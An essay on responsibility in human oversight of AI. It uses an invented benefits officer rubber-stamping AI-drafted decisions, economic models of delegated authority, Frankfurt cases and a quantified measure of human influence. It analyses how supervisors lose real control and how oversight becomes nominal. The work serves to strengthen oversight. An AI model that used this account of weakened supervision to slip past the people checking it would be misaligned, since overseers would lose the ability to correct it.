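# Holding control over an AI system and contributing to its outputs: two standards of responsibility

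## The supervisor's position and the words used to describe it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving people the authority to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Governments and companies use it in welfare offices, hospitals, cars and weapons, partly to catch mistakes and partly so that somebody answers for the ones that get through. A person can have authority over work without doing much of it, as a boss sometimes does. With a capable AI system, a supervisor can have the right to reject thousands of outputs a month while contributing almost nothing to them.

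In an invented case, a benefits officer works for a public agency that pays disability benefits. An AI system reads each claimant's file and drafts a decision, with reasons, to grant or refuse the claim. No decision takes effect until she signs it. She handles 200 files a day, which leaves about two and a half minutes for each, and she typically reverses two. She can refuse any draft, but in the other 198 the findings, reasoning and wording all come from the system, and her signature only makes them binding.

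Suppose that one of the 198 is a wrong refusal. Is she responsible for it because she could have stopped it, or not responsible because she added nothing to it? Her record of two reversals a day does not settle this, because the system could be very good, with few errors for her to catch, or poor, with errors she has no time to find.

The figures are invented, but the job is close to a real one. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans in fiscal year 2025, according to Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to a House subcommittee from the chief scientist of Congress's audit office. The department expects generative AI to take on document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication" of claims. Thomas warned that the opacity of such systems could make it harder for users and the department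 to detect errors. A VA official, Robert Orifici, assured the same subcommittee that a trained employee, not AI, decides every claim, as U.S. Medicine reported in *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. That assurance would also be true of the invented officer, since it covers who has the right to decide but not how much of the decision that person makes. VA employees have since complained that an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, according to Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*.

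### Four meanings of "responsible"

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "responsible" to make different claims. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship, which the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells. The captain is responsible for the safety of those aboard, because that is a captain's job. He says that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, and a civil court finds him responsible for the loss of life and property. He also remains morally responsible for the deaths.

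*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart to separate causing an outcome, having a duty that comes with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. Causing is the least demanding of these. Under the paper's test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The officer's signature easily meets this test because the wrong refusal has no effect without it. The work of whoever built the system also meets it, as does the claimant's own application. A test that includes so many people does little to identify which of them should answer for the refusal. Four further senses of "responsible" are more useful for that purpose, and the officer's position may differ on each.

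The officer has a duty to check the drafts, even before anything has gone wrong, but it may not be a reasonable duty. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other tasks. If a typical file runs to several hundred pages, she cannot check it properly in two and a half minutes, and the daily quota conflicts with the checking. She still has the duty, because these criteria are for judging whether someone assigned it well. They point to a failing by the manager who set the quota.

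What the officer must do also depends on why the agency wanted a human involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several reasons for including a person in an automated decision, among them correcting errors, respecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down, and having someone to hold accountable. An officer whose job is to correct errors needs time and information, while one whose job is to be accountable strictly speaking needs only to be identifiable. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers seldom say which reason they have in mind, and the benefits agency may well not have said either.

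Blame is harder to establish. Porter and colleagues hold that a person deserves blame only if she was a cause of the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. The officer might approve two drafts that wrongly refuse a claim. One states that the claimant sent no specialist's report, although the report is the top sheet in the file. In the other, the system has misread a measurement on page 340. She had the same right to reject both drafts and added equally little to each. Yet she looks blameworthy for the first and probably not for the second, because she could reasonably have known about only the first error.

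People do not always draw that line. Porter and colleagues describe the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs blame for the failure of a whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Their example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But she was the only party held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber. The case shows that the person with the last chance to intervene can end up answering alone for a failure that many people produced.

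Owing compensation is a legal matter, and it can part company with blame altogether. Under the ordinary rule of negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm of a kind the duty covers. But an employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong through vicarious liability, which rests on the relationship between them and requires no fault of the employer's own. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, puts this starkly: a person can be vicariously responsible without having made any causal contribution. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which fits negligence well enough, but vicarious liability is an exception to it as far as the employer is concerned. If the officer commits a legal wrong by signing carelessly, the agency might therefore owe the money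 though nobody in its management did anything wrong. (Special rules often protect public bodies, and these vary from country to country.)

Discussions of oversight tend to leave out credit. If most of the 198 decisions are correct and well reasoned, the officer deserves little praise for their reasoning, since none of it is hers. This does not apply to the two reversals.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on how ordinary people make these judgments. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, they surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about a fictitious blogger called Robin, who produces a post, skims it and publishes it. Some participants read that Robin had used a standard AI language model, some that Robin had used a model trained further on Robin's past writing, and some that Robin had written the post from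 information on the internet. The post turns out to be either useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated the credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

Robin received less credit for writing the post with the standard model than for writing it unaided, by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. Blame did not fall significantly in any of the three countries, and in the United Kingdom it rose by 11 points. A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore. When the model had been trained on Robin's own writing, credit returned to roughly the unaided level. Credit seems to depend on what a person contributed to the work, even long before, while blame doesn't seem to shrink when the model does the writing. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship, describes this pattern as users "losing on both sides".

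Like the officer, Robin has the power to release a text but little share in making it. However, Robin chose to use the model and to skim, whereas the officer works to a quota somebody else set. Because skimming is careless, participants may have blamed Robin for having the power to publish or for using it badly, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. It also measures the blame people assign, which may differ from the blame Robin deserves.

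### Words for the people involved

A supervisor is a person or organisation with authority to approve, stop, correct or override an AI system's work. The officer is a supervisor, and so is the head of her agency, who may never open a file but can switch the whole system off. The definition depends only on authority, so it includes people who cannot use their authority well. Economists have a theory of formal and real authority that addresses this gap between the right to decide and the ability to decide on good grounds.

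The most common terms for a supervisor's position, "in the loop" and "on the loop", have a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. A human is in the loop if no output can take effect without their action. A human on the loop can intervene in a system that otherwise runs without them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become, so the benefits officer is in the loop.

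Suppose the agency changed one setting, so that every draft went out at five o'clock unless she pulled it. She would now be on the loop. Baum and Laux regard this as a change in kind, since most decisions would no longer depend causally on anything she did. They are right about the causal structure, but if she kept catching the same two errors a day, every claimant would receive the same letter as before. The new setting changes what happens when she does nothing, but it need not change what she puts into the decisions. Baum and Laux call even a routine sign-off a "contribution", because the process cannot finish without it. A substantive contribution is an input that shapes what the output says or does, beyond letting it take effect. How to measure such a contribution is a separate problem.

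Writers also disagree about whether someone who only rubber-stamps decisions counts as a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. They do not require the individual to be effective, and they include many people whom others would describe as on the loop. Other scholars require the involvement to be meaningful, as did some of the three in their earlier work. The broader definition seems better for studying supervisors because it leaves open whether the human does any good. Under the stricter definition, a human in the loop is useful by definition, yet an agency could still use the phrase for officers who are not useful.

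Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone with the preparation and the position to monitor a system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but is not an overseer. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) reach a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. They argue that a supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have some control over it and be able to intervene in time.

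Besides the individual supervisor, two organisations are involved. The developer makes the AI system, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. In the example, a software company would be the developer and the benefits agency the deployer. The officer, as an employee of the deployer, is neither. Laws use different terms for these roles. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" instead of "developer", and its definition, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 3*, also covers a body that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. An agency that commissioned its drafting system and ran it under its own name could therefore be both provider and deployer. Colorado's 2026 statute uses "developer" and "deployer", and in discrimination cases the two share fault according to their relative responsibility, as the law firm Constangy explains in *That was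 fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

### Two standards

A control-based standard assigns responsibility to anyone who had the right or power to direct or prevent the act, whereas a contribution-based standard assigns it only to those whose own conduct helped bring about the result.

An example in *Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the appeal of basing responsibility on control. A manager who approves an email written by a secretary is responsible for sending it. By the same reasoning, the officer is responsible for all 200 decisions. The example is persuasive because the manager can read and understand the email. People can hold control with much less ability to use it. Crootof and colleagues cite US road-safety investigators who found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of the car less than one second before impact.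 Under a rule based only on who held control at the moment of the crash, the driver would be responsible, and carmakers would have a reason to design the handover that way.

A contribution-based standard spares the driver, but it is awkward when applied to the officer, because the less she reads, the less she contributes and the less she would seem to answer for. It doesn't automatically clear her, though, since the refusal needs her signature and signing is something she does. Much depends on whether allowing a refusal to take effect counts as helping to bring it about.

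Three bodies of law have had to deal with this choice, most of them long before AI systems were in use. Weapons law governs which weapons states may use and how, and governments now have to decide what a commander must know and do when a machine selects the target. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, and determines when an employer or client is responsible for what a representative did. Tort law lets injured people claim compensation for civil wrongs, sometimes from a company that could have prevented an accident on its premises but took no part in causing it.

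## What it means to hold control

The benefits officer can refuse any draft, and the head of her agency can switch the system off. Both hold control, though neither writes the decisions. People use "control" for at least four positions, and it helps to separate them before asking what follows from each.

The least demanding form of control is a right to decide, meaning that the rules treat a person's decision as the one that counts. A person can have this right without the power to exercise it. If the software sent every letter at noon whatever the officer clicked, she would still have the right to decide but couldn't stop a letter. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such choices "pseudo-options", and one of their examples is a stop button that doesn't work. Conversely, a technician who can cut the power to the server can stop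 every decision without having the right to make any.

The power to stop an AI system gives more control to someone who knows when to use it. The officer knows to use it when the system has wrongly marked a specialist's report as missing and the report is the top sheet of the file, but not when the system has misread a measurement on page 340. Her control can therefore differ from one file to the next.

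A person has still more control when she directs the work, which means deciding what the output says, for instance which evidence matters and how much. She can do this at one level only. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes research on automated driving that separates strategic, tactical and operational control, so that a person can influence a vehicle's behaviour without steering it. Similarly, an agency head who orders the system to give more weight to a claimant's own doctor directs part of every decision without opening a file. The officer does not direct any of the 198 decisions that she signs unchanged.

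Formal control is the recognised right to decide or intervene, even if no one uses it or could use it well. Real control is the ability to determine what happens, which requires both knowledge and the right to decide.

### Why a sensible supervisor stops reading

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. A principal (she) employs an agent (he) to look into at least three possible projects and recommend one. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing, which pays zero. Her favourite project pays her B. His favourite pays her αB on average, where α lies between zero and one and measures how well his interests agree with hers. He has probability e of learning what every project would pay. She has probability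 E of learning the same, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply as E grows.

If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and gets B. If she isn't, there is still a chance e that he is, and he then proposes his favourite. She cannot tell how good it is, but αB on average is better than nothing, so she approves it. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens. Her payoff is therefore:

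EB + (1−E)eαB − g(E)

She expects eαB without knowledge of her own and gets B with it, so becoming informed is worth B(1−eα) to her. She should keep investigating until the marginal cost of more certainty, g′(E), equals B(1−eα).

The table uses B = 100 and, to show how much she would investigate, a cost of 50E². This cost function was chosen for convenience and does not come from Aghion and Tirole. With these values, her best E is 1−eα.

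| e | α | Value of becoming informed | Her best E | Payoff if she never investigates | Net gain from investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.70 | 30 | 24.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 14.5 | 0.145 | 85.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | about 2 | 0.02 | 98 | 0.02 |

Her total payoff rises from 54.5 in the top row to about 98 in the bottom one, while the part that comes from her own investigating falls to almost nothing. She investigates less because, with an agent this good, she would be foolish to give up more than 2 for knowledge that is worth 2. Aghion and Tirole say that she then "rubber-stamps" his proposals, and that he has real authority although she keeps formal authority. Overload has a similar effect, because a principal with too many decisions to make has to give up more to learn about each one.

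A human agent puts in less effort if the principal often overrules him, so the principal can gain by intervening less. An AI system's ability to read a file presumably does not depend on how often the officer reverses it, so in the officer's case only the supervisor's behavior is left to consider.

In the officer's case, B is the value of a correct decision, e is the chance that the system has understood the file, and α reflects how close its drafts come to what she would decide if she had read everything. But B depends on whose losses she counts. If she wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may lose months of income while she loses nothing. If she counts only what she stands to lose, she will read less than the claimant has reason to want.

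The average value of her own investigation can also mislead. Aghion and Tirole describe a special case in which α is the chance that both parties favour the same project, and she gets nothing from his favourite when they differ. If e and α are both 0.99, the average is 2 because she would gain nothing by investigating 98 files in a hundred and the full 100 on each of the other two. Reading every file would be a waste, but a good way to spot the doubtful ones would be worth a lot.

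A footnote in the paper points to a remedy that takes less work. The rubber-stamping result depends on the agent's favourite option never being worse for her than nothing. If it could be worse, and he can give her evidence she can verify, she can withhold approval until he rules out the harmful option. The officer could likewise decline to sign any refusal that does not cite the page it relies on, so that she would need to check one page rather than several hundred.

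The model also has an equivalent of the setting that sends every draft out at five o'clock unless she pulls it. Aghion and Tirole call it "contingent delegation," in which the agent needs no approval, but the principal can reverse his decision later at a cost. She then steps in only when the loss from his decision exceeds that cost.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, extended the model to an employer who has both a human agent and an AI system. The AI now does the employer's learning for her, finding her best option with probability E at no extra cost, and the open question is how hard the human agent will work. He gets b from his own favourite option and βb from the one the AI recommends. He works until the marginal cost of effort reaches (1−Eβ)b if he has the final say, or (1−E)b, which is lower, if the AI does.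 The right to decide therefore makes him try harder, but either way he tries less as the AI gets better, and Athey, Bryan and Gans warn that he may "fall asleep at the wheel".

The drop can be large. Under the paper's simplest cost function, his effort equals whichever of those two expressions applies. With b at 1 and β at 0.9, his effort falls from 0.55 to 0.19 when the AI improves from 0.5 to 0.9, even though he has the final say. The employer can end up worse off than with no AI. Suppose, under the same cost function, that the human's aims match hers perfectly and that she gives the final say to an AI that finds the answer half the time. She gets 0.75B, whereas the human alone would have got her the full B. That example is extreme, because it assumes that a person working alone would find it worthwhile to become certain. Still, Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may do well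 to choose a less reliable AI than the best she could get, or even one whose recommendations the human dislikes, to keep him alert.

All these results assume that people know how good the agent is. Athey and colleagues make the AI's capability common knowledge, and Aghion and Tirole's principal knows α. A real supervisor has only an estimate. Suppose the officer believes that e and α are both 0.99, but α is really 0.6. She would value becoming informed at about 2, when its true value is about 41. At the cost assumed in the table, she would therefore study only 2 per cent of her files, or four a day. If she chose them at random and read them to the end, she would notice a fault that large within days.

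A narrower fault could go undetected for much longer. If the system goes wrong only on one kind of file, which turns up once in 2,000, a supervisor who checks four random files a day would take about 500 working days on average to see one. By then about fifty claimants would have received a wrong decision. A thorough check therefore corrects the file in hand and also provides evidence about α for every other file. The model leaves out this second benefit because it covers only a single decision, so it understates the case for checking whenever α is uncertain. It does explain why supervisors who trust a system are slow to discover that their trust is misplaced.

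### The intervener who never acts

Philosophers have long discussed a case in which a man has complete control over what another man does but never uses it. Frankfurt (1969) introduced the case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. He is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, and he will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against the act. He can then force the result with a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does not intervene.

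Jones could not have avoided the act. Yet Frankfurt thought Jones was clearly just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in leading him to act. A machine programmed to do what Black does could replace him in the story. Frankfurt proposed a narrower excuse, under which people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

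*Responsibility and Control* (1982), by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, concluded that responsibility need not require control. Fischer and Mark Ravizza later tied responsibility to control again by distinguishing two kinds of control. Regulative control includes the power to do otherwise, which guidance control does not require. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises the two requirements of guidance control. The process that leads to the act must be able to recognise strong reasons for or against it, and act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. Jones has guidance control but not regulative control, and Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is enough for responsibility.

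Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that the example is incoherent because it needs a mechanism that could cause Jones to perform an action he cannot avoid, and nothing caused in that way would fit our concept of acting. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new version designed to avoid earlier objections. This dispute is about Jones, but it is Black who resembles a supervisor.

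Suppose that Jones's act was a killing. Black contributed nothing to it, and Frankfurt stresses that everything happened just as it would have without Black. Black is therefore not responsible for the death under a contribution-based standard, but he is under a control-based standard, because he had the power to determine what Jones would do.

The answer seems to depend on what else Black could have done. If he could only push Jones towards the killing, he had no way to save the victim. He is a wicked man and to blame for what he was ready to do, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for the death. If he could equally well have made Jones hold back, he knowingly let someone die whom he could have saved, and his having done nothing is a poor defence. A power to guarantee a result is therefore a weaker ground for responsibility than a power to prevent it. (The charge against Black would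 then be one of omission, which Fischer, in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, treats as a further problem.)

The officer does have the power to prevent, because she can refuse to sign any file. But unlike Jones, who acted on his own reasons even though he had no alternative, she signs or refuses with very little regard to the claim itself. If the system had read the measurement on page 340 correctly and granted the benefit, she would have signed that draft just as readily.

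### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, set out what a supervisor needs in order to reduce risk. They name four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the courses open to her and carry it through.
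- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

They deliberately leave "enough" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different things. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

The officer has causal power as long as her refusals are final. She would lose it if the agency passed each rejected draft to a colleague until somebody signed. Her epistemic access is good for errors on the top sheet and poor for most others. The work itself may weaken her self-control. Sterz and colleagues say that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, and reviewing 200 similar files a day might be that dull. Her intentions depend partly on the paperwork. Sterz and colleagues warn that supervisors who must file a report on every override may let an output stand when they have no good explanation for overriding it. If each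 report took the officer ten minutes, reporting one reversal would take as long as reviewing four files.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave a similar job to four small groups of experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about fifteen seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to identify the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline answers, and they asked for a way to contribute meaningfully. The workshops were small and the task was artificial, but the participants' complaint suggests that a bad arrangement can reduce a supervisor's motivation as well as her knowledge.

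According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one who also means well. This is awkward for an agency that wants the officer mainly as someone to blame. Because the quota keeps her from reading the files, on this account she is not responsible for the errors she misses.

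The account also requires only the *power* to bring about a causal connection, not the use of that power. A version of Black who could have held Jones back would meet all three conditions for responsibility without doing anything, so this is a control-based standard that also requires knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experimental study of oversight, starts from a stricter rule, under which a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if her actions causally led to it. The participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings suggest that people can tell a nominal choice from a real one, though they do not show who was responsible.

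### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply guidance control to the whole system of people and machines. They wanted a precise definition of "meaningful human control", which campaigners and governments first demanded for autonomous weapons. Like Baum and Laux, they think having a human in the loop is not enough, and they propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

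*Tracking* requires the system to respond reliably to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would have changed to match if the relevant facts or reasons had been different. An image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies failed this requirement because it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits system could fail in the same way if it had learned that thin files usually end in refusal. Its drafts might be right most of the time, and the officer could not detect the fault by reading them. A better test would be to add twenty irrelevant pages to a thin file and see whether the decision changed.

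A system can satisfy tracking by following the reasons of designers or legislators rather than the officer's. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the theory bases control mainly on this alignment and less on a causal link between controller and machine, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "control". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, good tracking resembles a high α, and a high α leads a supervisor to stop reading. A system could therefore track human reasons very well while the person who signs its decisions has almost no real control over them.

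*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. This leaves a gap even if everyone acts in good faith. The benefits agency would have such a gap if the developer's engineers knew that the system misreads scanned measurements, but only the officer, who has never heard of the problem, considered herself answerable for the decisions.

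Tracing also applies to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks feasible. An officer who never asked how the system handles scans might bear some responsibility, even though she could not have caught the error on the day. If she asked and the agency would not tell her, that responsibility shifts to the agency.

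Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that both conditions rely on reasons to settle more than they can. Sometimes the reasons make neither option better, yet the options aren't equal either. A choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist can be like this. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. In another of Kozlovski's examples, a commander facing mutinous soldiers could reasonably negotiate or punish, and no calculation would reveal a single best response. In such cases, reasons don't determine what a system that has to track them should do. Assigning each reason a numerical weight would produce an answer, but only by inventing precision that the reasons don't have.

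Tracing has a related problem. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel executive who rejects a job applicant on the advice of a system that he has good grounds to trust but that is in fact biased. Herbert cannot say why the system advised against her and becomes, in effect, "a messenger delivering the system's verdict". Making the system give its reasons may not solve this, because the reasons an AI system states may not be what produced its output. Even an accurate list of reasons for one option does not explain why the system chose it over another that also had good reasons.

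The objection doesn't apply to clear cases, such as a refusal that overlooks the top sheet, which no reasonable weighing of the evidence supports. It matters more when two specialists disagree about how far a claimant's pain prevents her from working. Rules about the burden of proof will settle some of these claims, but in others either a grant or a refusal could be reasonable. The system still drafts one or the other, and an officer who signs the draft lets the system make a choice that she could properly have made herself. Kozlovski suggests that supervisors may be especially unlikely to contest a draft in such cases, because they can see that it is reasonable. Some theorists would have AI systems make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the decision. Kozlovski worries that the system would then be of limited use if such cases are common. Even so, the officer would at least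 decide those claims herself.

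## What it means to contribute to an output

One test of whether an officer who signs a draft unread has contributed to it is whether the decision could have taken effect without her. Baum and Laux use this test to distinguish a gate from a switch. They call the involvement of a person in the loop *constitutive* and that of a person on the loop *corrective*.

The officer's involvement would be constitutive even if she signed all 200 drafts without reading them. Causal necessity is therefore not the same as substantive contribution.

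The corrective role comes closer. If the officer were on the loop and changed two drafts a day, she would be causally necessary for those two outcomes but not for the other 198. Baum and Laux note in a footnote that someone in a corrective role becomes causally necessary for exactly the outputs she changes. These are also the outputs to which she contributes substantively.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) consider how many different outputs the human could bring about. They model an AI system as a program that pauses for a person's input. If she can only halt the program, they call her role "trivial monitoring". In "endpoint action", she answers one question and her answer becomes the output, while "involved interaction" allows any number of exchanges. With a route planner, trivial monitoring would only let a driver refuse the suggested route, and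 endpoint action would let her choose among several. In involved interaction, she could say that she wants to visit her sibling and then answer questions about dates and luggage.

The officer's role is endpoint action because she can turn a refusal into a grant. If she could only block a draft, her role would be trivial monitoring, however carefully she read. This classification describes what her job allows her to add, so finding out what she actually adds requires looking at her decisions.

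### Measuring influence

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to do that. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how far the final action depends on the human and not on the machine. Let Y be the automation's output and Z the final action. When the human has the last word, their score is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

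H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 99 per cent chance of happening has about 0.08 bits, and an outcome that is certain in advance has 0 bits. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action before the automation's output is known, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty once it is known. The score is the share of the initial uncertainty that remains, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human.

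Suppose the benefits system refuses half of all claims, and the officer reverses one refusal in 100 and one grant in 100, which gives her usual two reversals in 200 files. Half of the final decisions are still refusals, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Anyone who has seen a draft can predict her decision with 99 per cent confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.066 + 0.014. Her score is therefore about 0.08. This is eight times her reversal rate, because entropy gives more weight to a rare event than to a routine one.

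Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to an operator. One object in five is a target. The machine and the operator each observe a different property of the object, such as its electromagnetic signature and its appearance, and neither property is conclusive. The machine and the operator each have a sensitivity, d′, which is the distance between the average reading for a target and the average for a non-target, in standard deviations. The operator knows how good the machine is and combines its classification with her own observation optimally.

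Under these assumptions, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

She contributes more when her values differ from the designers'. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, she contributes less than 10 per cent if she and the designers weigh the possible mistakes the same way, but 40 to 50 per cent if her threshold for attacking differs from the machine's by more than a factor of ten. Similarly, an officer who thought a wrong refusal was much worse than the developer did would have more influence on the decisions, even if she were no better at reading files.

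The operator makes the final decision in every case. Her share shrinks because it is sensible to rely on a better machine, as it was for the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. Her score is also the same whether an attack needs her authorisation or goes ahead unless she aborts it, provided that she has time to act. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". However, they assume an ideal operator, and only experiments can establish how much real people contribute.

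### Influence and its value

The score is the same whether a person's influence makes decisions better or worse. Suppose the system refuses 100 of 200 claims and grants the rest, with two mistakes in each group. The table compares six ways of doing the officer's job. In the second and third rows, she reverses one refusal and one grant.

| What the officer does | Score | Correct decisions out of 200 |
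|---|---|---|
| Signs everything unread | 0 | 196 |
| Reverses two drafts, both wrongly | 0.08 | 194 |
| Reverses two drafts, both rightly | 0.08 | 198 |
| Reads everything and corrects all four errors | 0.14 | 200 |
| Ignores the drafts and flips a coin | 1 | about 100 |
| Reverses every draft | 0 | 4 |

The officer who decides by flipping a coin gets the highest possible score, because her decisions don't depend on the system's. The score is right about causation, since she alone determines what happens. But the claimants would be much better off if she signed the system's decisions without reading them.

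In the last row, the measure fails even on its own terms. An officer who reverses every draft changes all 200 decisions, yet she scores 0 because the formula detects unpredictability, and anyone who has seen the draft knows what she will do.

The general version of the formula makes this problem worse because it conditions on all the system's inputs and intermediate results, as well as its final recommendation. If the system reads a specialist's report correctly but gives it too little weight, and the officer always reverses the resulting refusals, her reversals are predictable from what the system read. She therefore gets no score for them, although she may have corrected the system's most serious fault.

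If the system makes no mistakes for a month, an expert who reads every file will rightly agree with every draft and score 0, the same as a colleague who reads nothing. But only the expert would have caught an error. Baum and Laux say that a corrective supervisor who watches without intervening makes no causal difference to the individual output. But she does certify the output, and she would have changed it if it had been defective.

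The expert's score would rise only slightly once the system made errors. If it made one error in every 200 files, spread evenly over refusals and grants, a flawless overseer would score about 0.05. Her score therefore reflects less of her value as the system improves. An agency could better distinguish her from her idle colleague by slipping in drafts with known errors and seeing who catches them.

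Douer and Meyer's measure captures one kind of influence, and it reveals when a person with the last word has almost none. It does not measure whether that influence improves the decisions, or any protection against errors that did not occur. A high score is therefore a poor target for an agency, because the agency could raise it by hiring worse officers.

### Setting the goal

The measure also counts only what varies from case to case. Suppose the agency head orders that the system be set to give more weight to a claimant's own doctor. Her order applies equally to every file and is already built into Y, so she gets no share of the score. Baum and Laux would call her involvement "anticipatory" if she can inspect the results and revise the order. She influences the decisions before anyone makes them, and she may well contribute more to them than all her officers together.

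A person's contribution is less clear when they only name a problem and leave the solution to an AI system. Several recent results in mathematics are useful examples because the people involved have described their own part in detail.

On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. A linear-time algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had spent decades looking for a linear-time method that made no random choices. They already had a linear-time method that did make random choices, and a non-random one that came extremely close to linear time. In a passage quoted in Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the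 three wrote that the paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was an OpenAI model called GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

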